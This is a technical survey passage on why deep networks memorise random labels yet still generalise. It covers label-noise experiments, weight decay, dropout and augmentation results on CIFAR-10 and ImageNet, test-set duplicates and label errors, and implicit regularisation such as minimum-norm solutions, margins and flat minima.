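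Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found this order experimentally in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They replaced 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained a small convolutional network similar to AlexNet. Its accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before it had fitted most of the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels.

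To measure how complicated the network's decisions were, Arpit and colleagues searched near each validation image for a slightly altered copy that the network would classify differently. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The share of images with such a copy rose sharply as the network went from learning the pattern to fitting the noise. Fitting the random labels had made the boundaries between classes more complicated, so they passed close to many more images.

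They also trained an MLP for a single epoch from 100 different starting points. With real data, it got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Real images with random labels fell between the two, which suggests the network still made some use of features that images share.

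Results on training time are less consistent. In Arpit and colleagues' experiments, fitting time grew with the size of the training set, and more steeply when more of the images were noise. Attri and Guth found that convolutional networks needed fewer epochs as the training set grew. The two studies used different networks, kinds of noise and accuracy thresholds (100% training accuracy for Arpit and colleagues, 95% for Attri and Guth), so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

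In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) timed the two stages more precisely. In each of their 89 main runs, they trained an MLP with 669,706 parameters on MNIST for 200 epochs. In most of these runs, they changed a fixed share of the labels to a randomly chosen incorrect class. The table shows averages over ten runs at each noise rate. A wrong label counts as memorised when the network predicts it for that training image.

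| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Epoch when 10% of wrong labels were memorised | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 |

After five epochs of training, the network gave the true class for 96% of the mislabelled images when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. It had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. The network first learns the most common label for each digit, which is still the true class at 80% noise because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. For example, 20% of the images of a "3" still have the label 3, but only about 9% have any particular wrong label.

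When label noise has a pattern, the network can learn the pattern instead of memorising individual images. Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of the labels to the next digit up, and after only one epoch the network predicted the changed label for 21% of the affected images. A network that couldn't tell which images had wrong labels would have done so for about 19%, so most of the 21% came from learning the rule, not from memorisation.

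Labels that are all wrong still have a pattern, because each one rules out a class and so carries log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits about the true class. When every label was changed to an incorrect class, the network learned to avoid the true class, and its final test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. With uniformly random or shuffled labels, test accuracy was 10.1%, and the network memorised 86% to 88% of the labels in 200 epochs, compared with 96% when they were all wrong. A random-label test therefore has to let some images keep their true label by chance, as the test by Zhang and colleagues did.

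Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions to one MLP design, two small datasets and artificial noise. None of the main runs with wrong labels reached 99.9% training accuracy, although later runs with stochastic gradient descent did. The evidence on timing for convolutional networks comes mainly from Arpit and colleagues and shows the same order.

### What random labels teach a network

A network trained on random labels learns something about the images themselves. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued training on 25,000 different images. With suitable settings, the network learned the new labels faster than one starting from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself speed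 up later learning, but the advantage remained when they scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round of training.

Maennel and colleagues traced the effect to the first layer, whose filters adapt to the statistics of small image patches. The principal components of the patches are the directions in which their pixel values vary most, such as overall brightness or a gradient from one side to the other. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that training on random labels leaves the first-layer weights with the same principal components as the data. The proof uses symmetry. The random starting weights and random labels have no preferred direction, so any preferred directions in the trained weights must come from the inputs. They observed the same alignment on CIFAR-10. It also occurred with real labels, probably because a 3-by-3-pixel patch contains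 almost no information about the class.

In a small convolutional network, random filters drawn with the same statistics as the trained ones gave nearly all of the advantage. Maennel and colleagues then constructed starting weights from the images, without training on random labels. With three convolutional layers set this way, a network reached 40% test accuracy after 100 training steps, compared with 31% from ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56% and 53%.

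These changes in the filters also show that real networks adapt their features even when the labels are random. This limits the simple calculation for wide networks, which assumes that K stays constant and the features barely change.

Later layers trained on random labels can slow learning on new labels. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, VGG16 learned the new labels more slowly than a network starting from scratch. Many of its later ReLU units had specialised so much that they output zero for most new images, which left the network with less usable capacity. The effect was smaller in wider networks. Even when training on random labels sped up later learning, the final test accuracy on real labels was lower.

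When only some labels are random, the hidden layers can also keep information about the true classes, which the network's output does not use. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* tests this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations of a trained network's hidden layer as input. For each class, the probe finds the directions that best describe the layer's activations on training images with that label, including the wrongly labelled ones. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions best fit the image's activations.

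With 80% of the labels redrawn at random, a convolutional network classified 25% of test images correctly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. A probe, or simple classifier, on one of the network's layers classified about 75% correctly. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best probe was more than twice as accurate on test images as the network when 80% of the labels were redrawn. With only 20% redrawn, it was slightly less accurate than the network. Several other simple classifiers worked about as well as probes.

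The probe succeeds because it describes whole classes and does not have to reproduce each label. When 80% of labels are redrawn at random from the ten classes, 28% of the images labelled "coat" are coats, and each other class makes up 8%. When all the labels are redrawn, every label covers the same mixture of images, and the probe loses its advantage.

Even then, a probe built with the true labels reached 95% test accuracy on an MLP trained on entirely random MNIST labels and 69% on the Fashion-MNIST network, but only 4% on AlexNet with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These results are weaker evidence about what the network learned, because the probe supplies the true labels and simple classifiers can do well on MNIST from the raw pixels. They do show that memorising random labels does not always erase the differences between real classes from a network's hidden layers.

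## How much do networks overfit CIFAR-10, and how much do weight decay, dropout and data augmentation help?

Convolutional networks trained on the true labels usually fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and misclassify between about 3% and 24% of the test images. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation can reduce the test error, but the network usually still fits its whole training set. Data augmentation tends to help most. A better network design can help as much as adding regularisers.

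### Weight decay and random crops

In classical learning theory, an explicit regulariser trades some fit to the training data for a simpler function. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the standard method, which minimises the sum of the training error and a penalty that is larger for functions from more flexible classes. The chosen function may make some training errors, but the theory gives a stronger guarantee about its performance on new data. Adding a regulariser should therefore raise the training error and narrow the generalisation gap.

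Weight decay is a penalty of this kind for neural networks. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, write the regularised loss as

L(w) = cross-entropy + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With this loss, a gradient step of size η is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × (gradient of the cross-entropy),

so every weight shrinks slightly at each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the shrinkage is 0.005% per step, or about 2% over an epoch of 391 batches. A weight stays large only if the training images keep pushing it up. A pattern that thousands of frogs share does this in almost every batch, but a single mislabelled frog does it once per epoch. Weight decay should therefore make exceptions harder to fit than shared patterns.

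Data augmentation alters the training images in ways that leave their labels correct. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 take inputs of 28 by 28 pixels, which always come from the centre of the image when there is no augmentation. With random crops, the input can be any of the 25 windows of that size, and it changes from epoch to epoch. A more common recipe adds a border of four pixels, cuts out a random 32 by 32 window and flips half of the images left to right, which gives 162 versions of each image. With either method, a network cannot identify a training image by the exact values of a few pixels in fixed positions.

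Zhang and colleagues turned random crops and weight decay on and off separately, with true labels:

| Network | Random crops | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | no | no | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Small Inception | no | yes | 100% | 86.03% | 13.97 |
| Small Inception | yes | no | 100% | 89.31% | 10.69 |
| Small Inception | yes | yes | 100% | 89.05% | 10.95 |
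| Small AlexNet | no | no | 100% | 76.07% | 23.93 |
| Small AlexNet | no | yes | 100% | 77.36% | 22.64 |
| Small AlexNet | yes | no | 99.82% | 79.66% | 20.16 |
| Small AlexNet | yes | yes | 99.90% | 81.22% | 18.68 |

Small Inception fitted every training image, with or without random crops and weight decay. Random crops reduced its test errors from 1,425 images to 1,069, a quarter fewer. Weight decay raised its test accuracy by 0.28 points without crops and lowered it by 0.26 points with them. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In AlexNet, weight decay raised test accuracy by 1.3 points without crops and 1.6 with them. It added about one point in small Inception without batch normalisation and in the larger MLP, but nothing in the smaller MLP.

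The choice of network mattered more than either regulariser. Small Inception without any regularisers beat AlexNet with both of them by 4.5 points. Zhang and colleagues drew the same lesson from their ImageNet results, and concluded that regularisers are unlikely to be the fundamental reason networks generalise.

Augmentation also helps more than weight decay in a small example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A network trained on 12 images reached 72.7% validation accuracy. Weight decay raised this to 84.0%, and using 20 altered copies of each image raised it to 95.3%. Training accuracy was 100% in all three cases.

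The benefit of augmentation varies a lot between networks. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), a ResNet trained without weight decay reached 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and 94% with crops and flips. Both runs used an experimental regulariser. The network kept a first layer designed for larger images, which may explain its low accuracy without augmentation.

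### Dropout and the ImageNet runs

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout, which omits each hidden unit with a probability of one half each time the network processes a training image. A unit therefore cannot depend on particular other units to correct its mistakes. If a network recognises an unusual image of a frog by a combination of ten hidden units, all ten are present only about once in 1,024 presentations of that image. Dropout disrupts features that are useful on their own much less.

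When predicting on new images, the network uses all its units but halves their outgoing weights, because twice as many units are active as during training. This approximates averaging the predictions of a huge number of networks that share weights. For a network with one hidden layer of N units and a softmax output, halving the weights gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of the predictions of all 2ᴺ possible networks.

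Hinton and colleagues applied dropout to the last hidden layer of a convolutional network, and its test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 16.6% to 15.6%. The benefit was larger on a 1,000-class version of ImageNet, where the error fell from 48.6% to 42.4%.

Zhang and colleagues used dropout only in their ImageNet runs with Inception V3. The table gives their results with true and random labels.

| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
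|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81% | 0.12% |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On ImageNet with true labels, removing all three regularisers lowered test accuracy by 18 points, from 77.84% to 59.80%, and widened the gap between training and test accuracy from about 14 points to 40. Augmentation alone recovered 13 of the 18 points. The regularisers matter much more here than for small Inception on CIFAR-10, and they behave more as classical theory predicts, because training accuracy is lower with them on. Even so, 59.80% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The true class is among the unregularised network's top five guesses for 80.38%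 of images, compared with 83.6% for AlexNet, which used regularisers, in 2012.

### Random labels with regularisers on

A regulariser that prevents memorisation should let a network fit true labels but not random ones. Weight decay instead reduced Inception V3's fit to true labels by about 9 percentage points and its fit to random labels by about 7. With both weight decay and dropout, the network fitted 91.18% of the random labels, slightly more than with weight decay alone.

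With weight decay, small Inception and the MLPs still fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge on random labels. Weight decay did not stop AlexNet from fitting the true labels of all 50,000 training images, and it reached 77.36% accuracy on the test images.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error. The second half of this claim holds despite the AlexNet exception, because small Inception with weight decay still fitted random labels perfectly and had a gap of about 90 points. The exception does count against the abstract's stronger claim that explicit regularisation leaves the fitting of random labels "qualitatively unaffected". Whether a regulariser prevents the fit depends on the network and probably on the regulariser's strength.

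Arpit and colleagues varied the strength of each regulariser, training separate networks on real CIFAR-10 labels and on random ones at each strength. Several regularisers could reduce training accuracy on random labels while leaving the best validation accuracy on real labels almost unchanged. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on slightly altered images chosen to fool it. They describe the effect as a limit on the speed of memorisation, so longer training might still have fitted the random labels.

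Ordinary dropout does not always stop networks from fitting random labels. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that VGG-like networks fitted random CIFAR-10 labels even with half of the units in their fully connected layers dropped. Dropout was not applied to the convolutional layers, which may be why it had less effect than in the experiments by Arpit and colleagues. The paper's own method, Sparse Variational Dropout, appeared to discourage memorisation.

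Reducing memorisation does not necessarily improve test accuracy. Becker and colleagues measured memorisation by the accuracy of an extra layer that predicts random labels. In a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, dropout, weight decay and label smoothing all lowered this accuracy. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. Becker and colleagues then penalised the main network whenever the extra layer succeeded, which reduced the layer's accuracy to chance. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the best setting of this penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. For the wide residual network on CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy, while training accuracy stayed the same.

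Becker and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how well the training set covers each type of image. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with about 1,300 for ImageNet, so more of its images may be the only examples of their type. This fits Feldman's argument about rare examples.

### Starting points and timing

How much a network needs regularisers depends on the standard it is judged by. Small Inception did far better than chance without them, but they can more than halve the remaining error of a good modern network.

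Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every combination of augmentation, weight decay and momentum. Momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next, is normally used to speed up training rather than to regularise. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every setting. The test accuracies in the table are averages over five runs.

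| Training method | Test accuracy from random starting weights | Test accuracy after first fitting random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
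| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

From random starting weights, augmentation and weight decay together raised the accuracy of the network trained with momentum from 89.2% to 95.3%. The effect of weight decay depended on which other methods were used, so a single comparison with and without it can be misleading. It added 2.5 percentage points to plain gradient descent, nothing to momentum alone, and 1.9 points to momentum with augmentation.

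The last column shows whether gradient descent alone finds solutions that generalise well. Liu and colleagues made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random part of each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained the network until it fitted these labels, then continued training on the real images with their true labels. Plain gradient descent again reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% without the random-label stage. Both networks had the same design and fitted the same real images perfectly, so the 29-point difference came from the weights they had when training on those images began.

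Plain gradient descent seems to change the memorising network only slightly. The weights moved by 0.95 times their final size when training started from random weights, but by only 0.21 times when it started from the memorising network. Adding augmentation, weight decay and momentum raised this to 12.4 times, although some of the increase may arise because weight decay makes the final weights smaller.

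Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought, because it helps training find simple solutions. Their results support this for networks with bad starting weights, but ordinary training starts from random weights, and from there the unregularised network reached 84.8% accuracy. Explicit regularisation was also not the only remedy for a bad start, since momentum alone removed almost all of the damage. Maennel and colleagues also found lower final accuracy on real labels after training on random ones.

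Golatkar and colleagues found that much of the benefit of regularisation comes early in training. They trained ResNet-18 and All-CNN, a network built entirely from convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. In each run they turned either weight decay or data augmentation off partway through, or turned it on late, and kept the other on throughout. Turning the regulariser off after about 100 epochs gave roughly the same test error as keeping it on to the end, about 5%. But when weight decay started only at epoch 50, the final error was about 7%, despite another 150 epochs of training with it.

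This is hard to explain if weight decay works by changing which final solution has the lowest loss. A network generalised well when weight decay was removed early, even though it finished training on the unregularised loss, and generalised worse when weight decay was added late, even though it finished on the regularised loss. Small final weights do not explain the difference either. Applying weight decay only during the first 50 epochs produced larger final weights than applying it from epoch 25 to 75, but better test accuracy.

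The learning rate complicates this result because it fell by 3% per epoch, reaching about a fifth of its starting value by epoch 50. Weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times the decay coefficient, so it was also weaker late in training. Golatkar and colleagues found a similar pattern when the rate fell in a few large steps instead, but a run with a constant rate was inconclusive because the network did not converge. Timing mattered less for data augmentation, since 50 epochs of it had much the same benefit at any stage of training.

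### A replacement test set

All of these CIFAR-10 accuracies come from the standard test set. Recht and colleagues built a replacement set, CIFAR-10.1, which provides a check on them. To match the original mixture of images, they first traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search keyword in Tiny Images. The 25 most common keywords per class cover more than 95% of the dataset. Matching them matters because the classes have unexpected contents. For example, the most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber". One researcher then selected about 9,000 candidates by following the original labelling instructions, and another removed unclear ones. The team also removed near-duplicates and ran no classifiers on the images until the set was finished.

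Every model was less accurate on the new images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* divides such a drop into three parts:

- **Adaptivity:** researchers have tuned their designs to the old test images, so the old accuracy is too high.
- **Distribution:** the new images come from a slightly different, harder mixture.
- **Sampling:** a random draw of 2,000 images happens to be hard.

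Sampling cannot explain the drop, because chance moves an accuracy near 90% on 2,000 images by only about 1.3 points either way. Adaptivity, or tuning to the old images, does not fit the pattern of the drops, because it should have hurt the newest designs most, and they lost the least accuracy. The best model in the 2019 study fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an AlexNet-style network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%.

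Harder images produce this pattern naturally. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* illustrates how with a simple model. Each network has a skill s, the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises steeply in the middle and flattens out near 100%. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every network. The ranking then stays the same, and the most accurate networks lose the least because they are on the flat part of the curve. A fall of 0.44 turns accuracies of 88.5%, 93.0% and 98.4% into 77.7%, 85.0% and 95.6%. The measured accuracies on the new images were 77.5%, 84.9% and 95.5%.

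The model's close match shows that one small change in difficulty is enough to produce both the drop and the unchanged ranking. It does not prove that the images differ in this way, and the 2019 paper presents the model only as an illustration.

An experiment on ImageNet shows that the labelling procedure can easily change a test set's difficulty. The researchers built three new test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how many paid annotators had agreed that a photograph showed its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the set with the most agreement and 11.8 points lower on the set whose level of agreement most closely matched the original's.

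Recht and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy. Retuning the learning rate, dropout and weight decay of a VGG network for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%. This suggests that the new images are not very different in kind from the originals, but the evidence is weak because the added images made up only 2% of the training set.

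They also trained three designs on the old test set and four fifths of the old training set, then measured accuracy on the remaining fifth. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, compared with 93.0% on the standard test set. The old test images are therefore not unusually easy for these designs, as they would be if the designs had adapted to them. The 2019 paper still leaves open the possibility that tuning inflates every model's accuracy by about the same amount. Ruling this out would probably require new images from exactly the same source and selection process.

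The benefits of data augmentation carry over to the new images and may be larger there. Augmenting with flipped images raised the accuracy of a classifier built on 256,000 random filters by 1.4 points on the old test set and 3.2 points on the new one. Cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training image, improved one of the best networks by only 0.12 points on the old test set but by about 1.5 points on the new one. The new test set has only 2,000 images, so the 1.5-point figure is imprecise.

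### Near-duplicates and label errors

Some CIFAR-10 test images are almost identical to training images, so a network can classify them from memory. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a trained network's features to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. Most were the same photograph with a different crop, scale or colour balance. ResNet-110 made no errors on the test images that had a duplicate in the training set, but misclassified about 5.3% of the whole test set.

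Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from Tiny Images and retrained six convolutional designs. Test error rose by 0.30 to 0.52 points, averaging 0.41. The ranking stayed the same except that a wide residual network and a DenseNet, whose errors had differed by 0.01 points before the replacement, swapped places.

Recht and colleagues used a broader definition and counted about 800 near-duplicates, 8% of the test set. Even that many duplicates account for little of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. If a network with 93% accuracy classified all 800 correctly, its accuracy on the other 9,200 images would be 92.4%. Memorising duplicates therefore inflates CIFAR-10 accuracy by roughly half a point and hardly affects comparisons between networks.

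Label errors are also rare in the CIFAR-10 test set. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for them by cross-validating a VGG network on the test set, so that each image's prediction came from a network that had not seen its label. They flagged 275 images where the prediction strongly disagreed with the label, and showed each to five paid annotators. For 54 images, or 0.54% of the test set, fewer than three of the five agreed with the original label. For 18 of these, a majority chose the class that the network had predicted, and for 32 there was no majority. There may be more errors, because the annotators saw only the flagged images.

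Correcting the errors in the test labels did not change the ranking of the models Northcutt and colleagues tested, but on the mislabelled images, larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. If the share of mislabelled test images rose by 5 percentage points, VGG-11 would overtake the larger VGG-19 on corrected labels. Systematic mistakes, such as regularly confusing two similar animals, can appear in both the training and test labels, so a larger network can learn them and gain test accuracy by repeating them.

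### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The 85% to 89% test accuracy that small Inception reached in 2016 is low by current standards. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained convolutional networks from scratch on only the CIFAR-10 training images. They reached 94% in 3.29 seconds and 96% in 46.3 seconds on one graphics processor. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) reports about 1.35 seconds for the 94% task on a newer processor. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) still uses Jordan's 94% recipe, with eight epochs and augmentation, as a benchmark.

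Models pretrained on much larger image collections do better. According to the survey *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), the original vision transformer reached 99.50% on CIFAR-10 after such pretraining. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% for a pretrained model with seven billion parameters, which the researchers adapted to CIFAR-10 by training only a single linear layer on top. The model's generalisation gap is therefore at most 0.4 points, compared with 4.7 points for the best ResNet-18 that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

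An accuracy of 99.6% leaves about 40 errors on the standard test set, fewer than the 54 images whose labels the annotators rejected. Differences between the best pretrained models may therefore depend on how often their predictions match doubtful labels. The test set is still useful for comparing networks trained only on CIFAR-10, because their accuracies differ by whole percentage points.

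## Why do networks that fit their training data exactly still generalise?

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training images exactly, and ordinary training tends to reach settings that also work on new images. Researchers call this tendency implicit regularisation, because it arises without an added penalty. The training algorithm is one source, and experiments that train networks without random batches, or even without gradients, suggest that the architecture is another. Researchers still disagree about whether existing theory explains why the functions that networks tend to learn suit real photographs.

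### The minimum-norm solution

Linear regression with more unknowns than equations is the simplest case. Let the rows x₁, …, xₙ of a matrix X be the training inputs, each with d numbers, and let y be the list of n targets. If d is larger than n and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors w satisfy Xw = y. For the squared loss, a gradient descent step is

w ← w − η Σ eᵢxᵢ, where eᵢ = w·xᵢ − yᵢ.

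Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to w. If w starts at zero, it therefore always has the form w = Xᵀα, where α is a list of n coefficients. Once the model fits exactly, Xw = y as well, so

XXᵀα = y.

This system has exactly one solution, so gradient descent can reach only one exact fit, w. Any other exact fit has the form w + v, where Xv = 0. The vector v is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w, so ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the exact fit with the smallest norm.

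The weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) both let a linear model exactly fit a single training example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and converges to (1, 2). It never reaches (5, 0) because it can only move along the direction (1, 2). The squared norms of the two solutions are 5 and 25, and they differ by the squared length of (4, −2), the vector from the first solution to the second. On a new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 5.

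The result depends on the starting point. From (4, −2), where the prediction is 0, the same algorithm ends at (5, 0), because training on this data doesn't change the weights' component along v. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 behaved similarly when it started from weights that had memorised random labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well this preference works in practice by solving XXᵀα = y with the dot products replaced by a Gaussian kernel, which measures how similar two images are. On MNIST, the exact fit had a test error of 1.2%, and adding a regulariser did not improve it. On CIFAR-10, the same method had a test error of 46% on raw pixels. When the images first passed through a convolutional layer with 32,000 random filters, the error fell to 17%, and adding a penalty on the weights reduced it only to 15%.

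The norm also fails to predict which features will work, although a small norm can single out one solution among those that use the same features. Preprocessing the MNIST images with wavelets, which respond to edges at different scales and angles, cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. Zhang and colleagues called the norm "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

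### Early stopping and batch normalisation

Stopping training early can also act as a regulariser, because the weights have less time to fit exceptions. Zhang and colleagues recorded the best test accuracy reached during training. On ImageNet without explicit regularisers, Inception V3 peaked at 63.16% and finished at 59.80%. With weight decay alone, it peaked at 72.57% and finished at 67.18%. These gains of 3 to 5 points from stopping at the peak are upper estimates, because using test accuracy to choose the stopping point inflates them. Zhang and colleagues saw no potential gain from early stopping on CIFAR-10.

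Batch normalisation stabilises training and usually improves test accuracy, although its designers did not intend it as a regulariser. Removing it from small Inception lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 4 percentage points, with or without weight decay. The network still scored 82% without it, so batch normalisation cannot explain why the network generalises.

### Large margins

With the cross-entropy loss, gradient descent keeps increasing the weights even after the network classifies every training image correctly, because larger scores still lower the loss. How well the network generalises depends on the direction in which the weights grow.

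With two classes, let m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. Suppose one image has m = 1 and another has m = 2, and growing weights multiply both by 10. The losses are then about e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻²⁰, so the first image's loss is about 22,000 times as large. The images closest to the decision boundary soon dominate the gradient, and training pushes the boundary away from them. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest images, measured relative to the size of the weights.

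*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites several proofs that gradient descent with this loss converges to a large-margin solution. With a squared loss, gradient descent favours small weights instead, and in linear networks it favours low-rank matrices. A large margin should help if new images resemble training images, because a small change to an image will not move it across the decision boundary.

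But gradient descent also pushes the boundary away from the training images once a network has fitted random labels, and that network still does no better than chance on new images. An explanation based on margins therefore has to show that real labels allow a much larger margin than random ones. Margin-based bounds can distinguish the two cases in principle, but according to Sterkenburg and colleagues, they are usually too loose to be informative for models that fit their training data exactly.

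### Noise and flat minima

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small batch, so the step equals the full gradient plus random noise. A popular theory is that this noise leads training to flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. If the loss at a distance δ from a minimum is ½aδ², a random displacement of 0.1 raises it by 0.5 when a = 100 but by only 0.005 when a = 1. Noise therefore dislodges the weights from a sharp minimum more easily than from a flat one.

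Some evidence links flatness to generalisation. Earlier experiments found that training with large batches, which are less noisy, led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. Kaddour, Liu and colleagues note in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* that two methods designed to find flat regions have improved generalisation. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points in training, and sharpness-aware minimisation seeks weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss.

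However, flatness is hard to measure meaningfully. Multiplying the weights entering a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but alters how sharply the loss responds to those weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear regression every exact solution has the same curvature, so flatness cannot explain why some generalise better than others.

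Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested directly whether the noise is needed. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all 50,000 images. With settings designed for small batches, it reached only 75.42%, compared with 95.70% for stochastic gradient descent. But 300 epochs gave it just 300 steps, while batches of 128 gave 117,000. They then changed the training method in stages:

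| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping as well | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate as well | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty computed on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

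Gradient clipping limits the length of each step and so makes training more stable. The gradient penalty imitates a side effect of small batches. Earlier theoretical work had shown that stochastic gradient descent with step size η behaves approximately as if it minimised

L(w) + (η/4) × (average over batches of ‖gradient of the batch loss‖²).

The extra term favours weights at which the loss on each batch is close to a minimum. Geiping and colleagues added it to the loss explicitly, using fixed blocks of images. Adding the same penalty to stochastic gradient descent had no significant effect, as expected if the noise already supplies it. Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient did not close the gap with stochastic gradient descent, so the form of the noise matters.

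These runs still used random crops and flips. When Geiping and colleagues removed augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while stochastic gradient descent reached 84.32% at its default settings and 90.07% after retuning. They also trained on a larger, fixed set containing ten altered copies of each image, all made before training. On this set, full-batch training reached 95.11% with no randomness after the starting weights were set, and stochastic gradient descent reached 95.20%.

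The experiment shows that good generalisation does not require noisy gradients. Regularisation may still be necessary, because every successful full-batch run used weight decay and the best ones also used the gradient penalty. Most of the original 20-point deficit came from poor optimisation. The penalty and the higher learning rate together added the last two points, removing nearly a third of the remaining errors.

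### The architecture's preference for simple functions

If the architecture favours functions that generalise, many training methods should work. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* tested this by training a VGG network with 11 gradient methods and 2 methods that do not follow the gradient. The results varied, but all 13 methods produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model.

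Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, removed the training algorithm almost entirely. Their "guess-and-check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats this until a network classifies all the training images correctly. It can favour small steps, large margins or flat regions only to the extent that such solutions take up more of the space of possible weights.

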